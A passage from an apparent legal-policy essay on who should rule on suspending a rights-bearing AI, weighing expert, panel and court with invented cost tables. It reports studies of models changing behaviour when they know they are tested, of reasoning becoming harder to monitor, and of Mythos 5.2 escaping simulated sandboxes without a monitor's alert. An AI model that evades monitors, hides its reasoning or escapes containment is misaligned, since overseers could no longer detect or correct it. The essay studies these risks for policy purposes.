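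That could matter a great deal in court. If a statute allowed suspension once a model's horizon passed 24 hours, an error of that size would mean that a measured horizon of 24 hours could correspond to anything from about 10 to 55 hours. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legislature setting a threshold in hours would need to know what that threshold meant in practice.

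METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks that a computer cannot check automatically, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This affects hearings about danger because causing serious harm may depend on planning and judgement as well as coding.

An AI's tendencies are even harder to measure, because the AI may know it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The figure was 32% to 36% for earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5,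 but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of the evaluation. A decision-maker would have to settle that dispute before relying on a good test result.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. AISI had predicted in May that oversight would get harder, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of these properties had weakened "faster than we anticipated". One problem is that models write down less of their reasoning. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without showing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would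 take about six minutes.

In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (enclosed computer environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

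This supports the kind of hearing that *Vitek* required, at which someone can challenge the expert's conclusion, though it doesn't suggest that a judge could measure an AI better than an engineer can. It also counts against relying too heavily on automatic monitoring. Alexander and Simon would let a trusted AI without rights identify dangerous AI persons and disable them temporarily, then have a board of humans and AI persons review the case. An automatic system could act quickly enough for an emergency, but it might miss the AIs that were best at hiding what they were doing.

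### Three suspensions with invented numbers

Invented numbers can show how the length of a suspension affects who should decide. Suppose that an in-house expert wrongly suspends an AI in 20% of cases, an outside panel in 12% and a court in 10%. Each day of wrongful suspension costs 1 unit. The panel's procedure costs 2 units more than the expert's, and the court's costs 4 units more than the panel's. For a suspension of D days, the expected costs, leaving out the expert's own fee, are:

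Expert: 0.20 × D

Panel: 0.12 × D + 2

Court: 0.10 × D + 6

The 3-day suspension might let engineers investigate an alert, and the 90-day suspension might let them rebuild a faulty test environment. The AI might stay off for 1,000 days if nobody knew how to make it safe.

| Length | In-house expert | Outside panel | Court | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.20 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.12 × 3 + 2 = 2.36 | 0.10 × 3 + 6 = 6.3 | Expert |
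| 90 days | 0.20 × 90 = 18 | 0.12 × 90 + 2 = 12.8 | 0.10 × 90 + 6 = 15 | Panel |
| 1,000 days | 0.20 × 1,000 = 200 | 0.12 × 1,000 + 2 = 122 | 0.10 × 1,000 + 6 = 106 | Court |

Compared with the expert, the panel saves 0.08 units a day on average, so it makes up for its extra 2 units after 25 days. The court saves a further 0.02 units a day and needs 200 days to make up for its extra 4. This is the *Mathews* inequality with the length of the suspension as the private interest. Nobody may know at the start how long a suspension will last, so each decision to continue should depend on how much longer the suspension is likely to last.

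Small changes in the error rates alter the results. If the expert erred in 14% of cases instead of 20%, the panel would become the better choice only after 100 days. At 90 days the expert would still be slightly better, with a total of 12.6 units against 12.8. If the court erred in only 5% of cases, it would become better than the panel after about 57 days. But if the court made as many mistakes as the panel, its extra burden would never be worthwhile. That last possibility is realistic, because the panel and the court in the Minnesota medication study agreed almost every time. Nobody knows the true rates for AI, partly because it is hard to find out whether a suspended AI would have done any harm.

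The table also assumes that waiting for a decision is harmless. Suppose instead that the AI keeps running until someone rules, and that each day of delay causes an average of 1 unit of harm because the AI may be dangerous. The expert decides at once, the panel takes 5 days and the court takes 20.

| Length | In-house expert | Outside panel | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.6 | 2.36 + 5 = 7.36 | 6.3 + 20 = 26.3 |
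| 90 days | 18 | 12.8 + 5 = 17.8 | 15 + 20 = 35 |
| 1,000 days | 200 | 122 + 5 = 127 | 106 + 20 = 126 |

Using the panel now leads to only slightly less harm than using the expert at 90 days, and using the court leads to only slightly less than using the panel at 1,000. If each day of delay caused 2 units of harm, the expert would lead to the least harm at 90 days and the panel at 1,000.

Letting the expert suspend the AI before any review avoids most of this loss. If a panel reviews the 90-day suspension on day 5, the total is 0.20 × 5 + 0.12 × 85 + 2 = 13.2 units, compared with 17.8 if the panel must rule before the suspension starts. If a court reviews the 1,000-day suspension on day 20, the total is 0.20 × 20 + 0.10 × 980 + 6 = 108 units instead of 126.

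These sums leave out the harm from dangerous AIs that a decision-maker wrongly allows to run. In the first table, the court's advantage over the panel at 1,000 days is 16 units. That advantage would disappear if the court released one more dangerous AI than the panel in every hundred cases and each such release caused 1,600 units of harm. A possible catastrophe could easily outweigh everything else, so the best decision-maker might be the one who misses the fewest dangerous AIs. That might not be the in-house expert, because the expert's employer may lose money from a suspension.

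### Copies and stored weights

The strongest objection to the comparison with commitment is that a suspended AI may lose very little. Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep, but consider it a smaller loss because the AI does not age. If a wrongful day of suspension counted as a loss of 0.1 units instead of 1, the panel would need 250 days to break even and the court would need 2,000. If suspension involved no loss, neither would ever break even by this calculation.

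But the AI probably loses something by being suspended. Alexander and Simon argue that a suspended AI does not give up future opportunities, which seems too strong. Someone else may finish its project while it is off, or the people it worked with may move on. The suspension may also become permanent if the company closes, loses the weights or stops paying to store them. Anthropic has promised to preserve weights only for as long as it exists. The calculation also leaves out the AI's interest in taking part in the decision, which a hearing would respect.

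Copies can push the result in the opposite direction. Suppose one order stops 1,000 copies, each with its own liberty interest, and one hearing decides for all of them. A wrongful suspension then does 1,000 units of harm a day, so the panel breaks even in 36 minutes and the court in just under five hours. If the law counts the copies as one AI, the figures are still 25 and 200 days. How the law counts copies therefore affects the result far more than a few percentage points of error. Extra copies can also increase the danger, so a fair calculation would have to count them on both sides.

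Alexander and Simon do not think the short-lived, overlapping copies of today's language models have the persistent identity that personhood requires. They find it easier to see that identity in a robot that has its own memory and hardware and cannot be backed up. But such a robot would be harder to suspend safely, because if it were damaged, there might be no copy to restore it from. A legislature would need to decide what holds the right before deciding who should hear the case. It would also have to decide whether evaluators may run extra copies of a rights-bearing AI for tests and then delete them.

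### Slow courts and scarce experts

Requiring a court ruling before every suspension could be dangerous because courts are slow. Once an AI is off, however, the delay mainly harms the AI. In the invented example, suppose the court takes 200 days to rule on a 1,000-day suspension. If the expert's decision stands until then, the total loss is 126 units. Adding a panel review on day 5 reduces the loss to 112.4 units, including the burden of both procedures. With the panel and no court, it would be 122.4. On these numbers, it is worth adding a faster review while the court case is pending and keeping the court as well.

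The shortage of independent experts is harder to solve. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and rising computing costs are making it harder for researchers to evaluate the most advanced models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. A government could save its experts for long suspensions, but it would still have few people to choose from.

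Outside experts can also gain a stake in a case. After its tests led to attacks on real people, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring, and had resumed most of its evaluation work by October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If someone proposed suspending Mythos 5 over the July incident, AISI would be an essential witness. It should not also sit on the panel, because it might prefer to blame the model rather than its own test environment.

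AI systems could eventually make up for some of the shortage, but they are not yet reliable enough to do the job alone. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. If AI systems did join a review board, at least some should come from a different developer than the suspended AI. Otherwise the AI members might have the same faults as the AI they were judging, a problem Berger saw in psychiatrists who share the same training.
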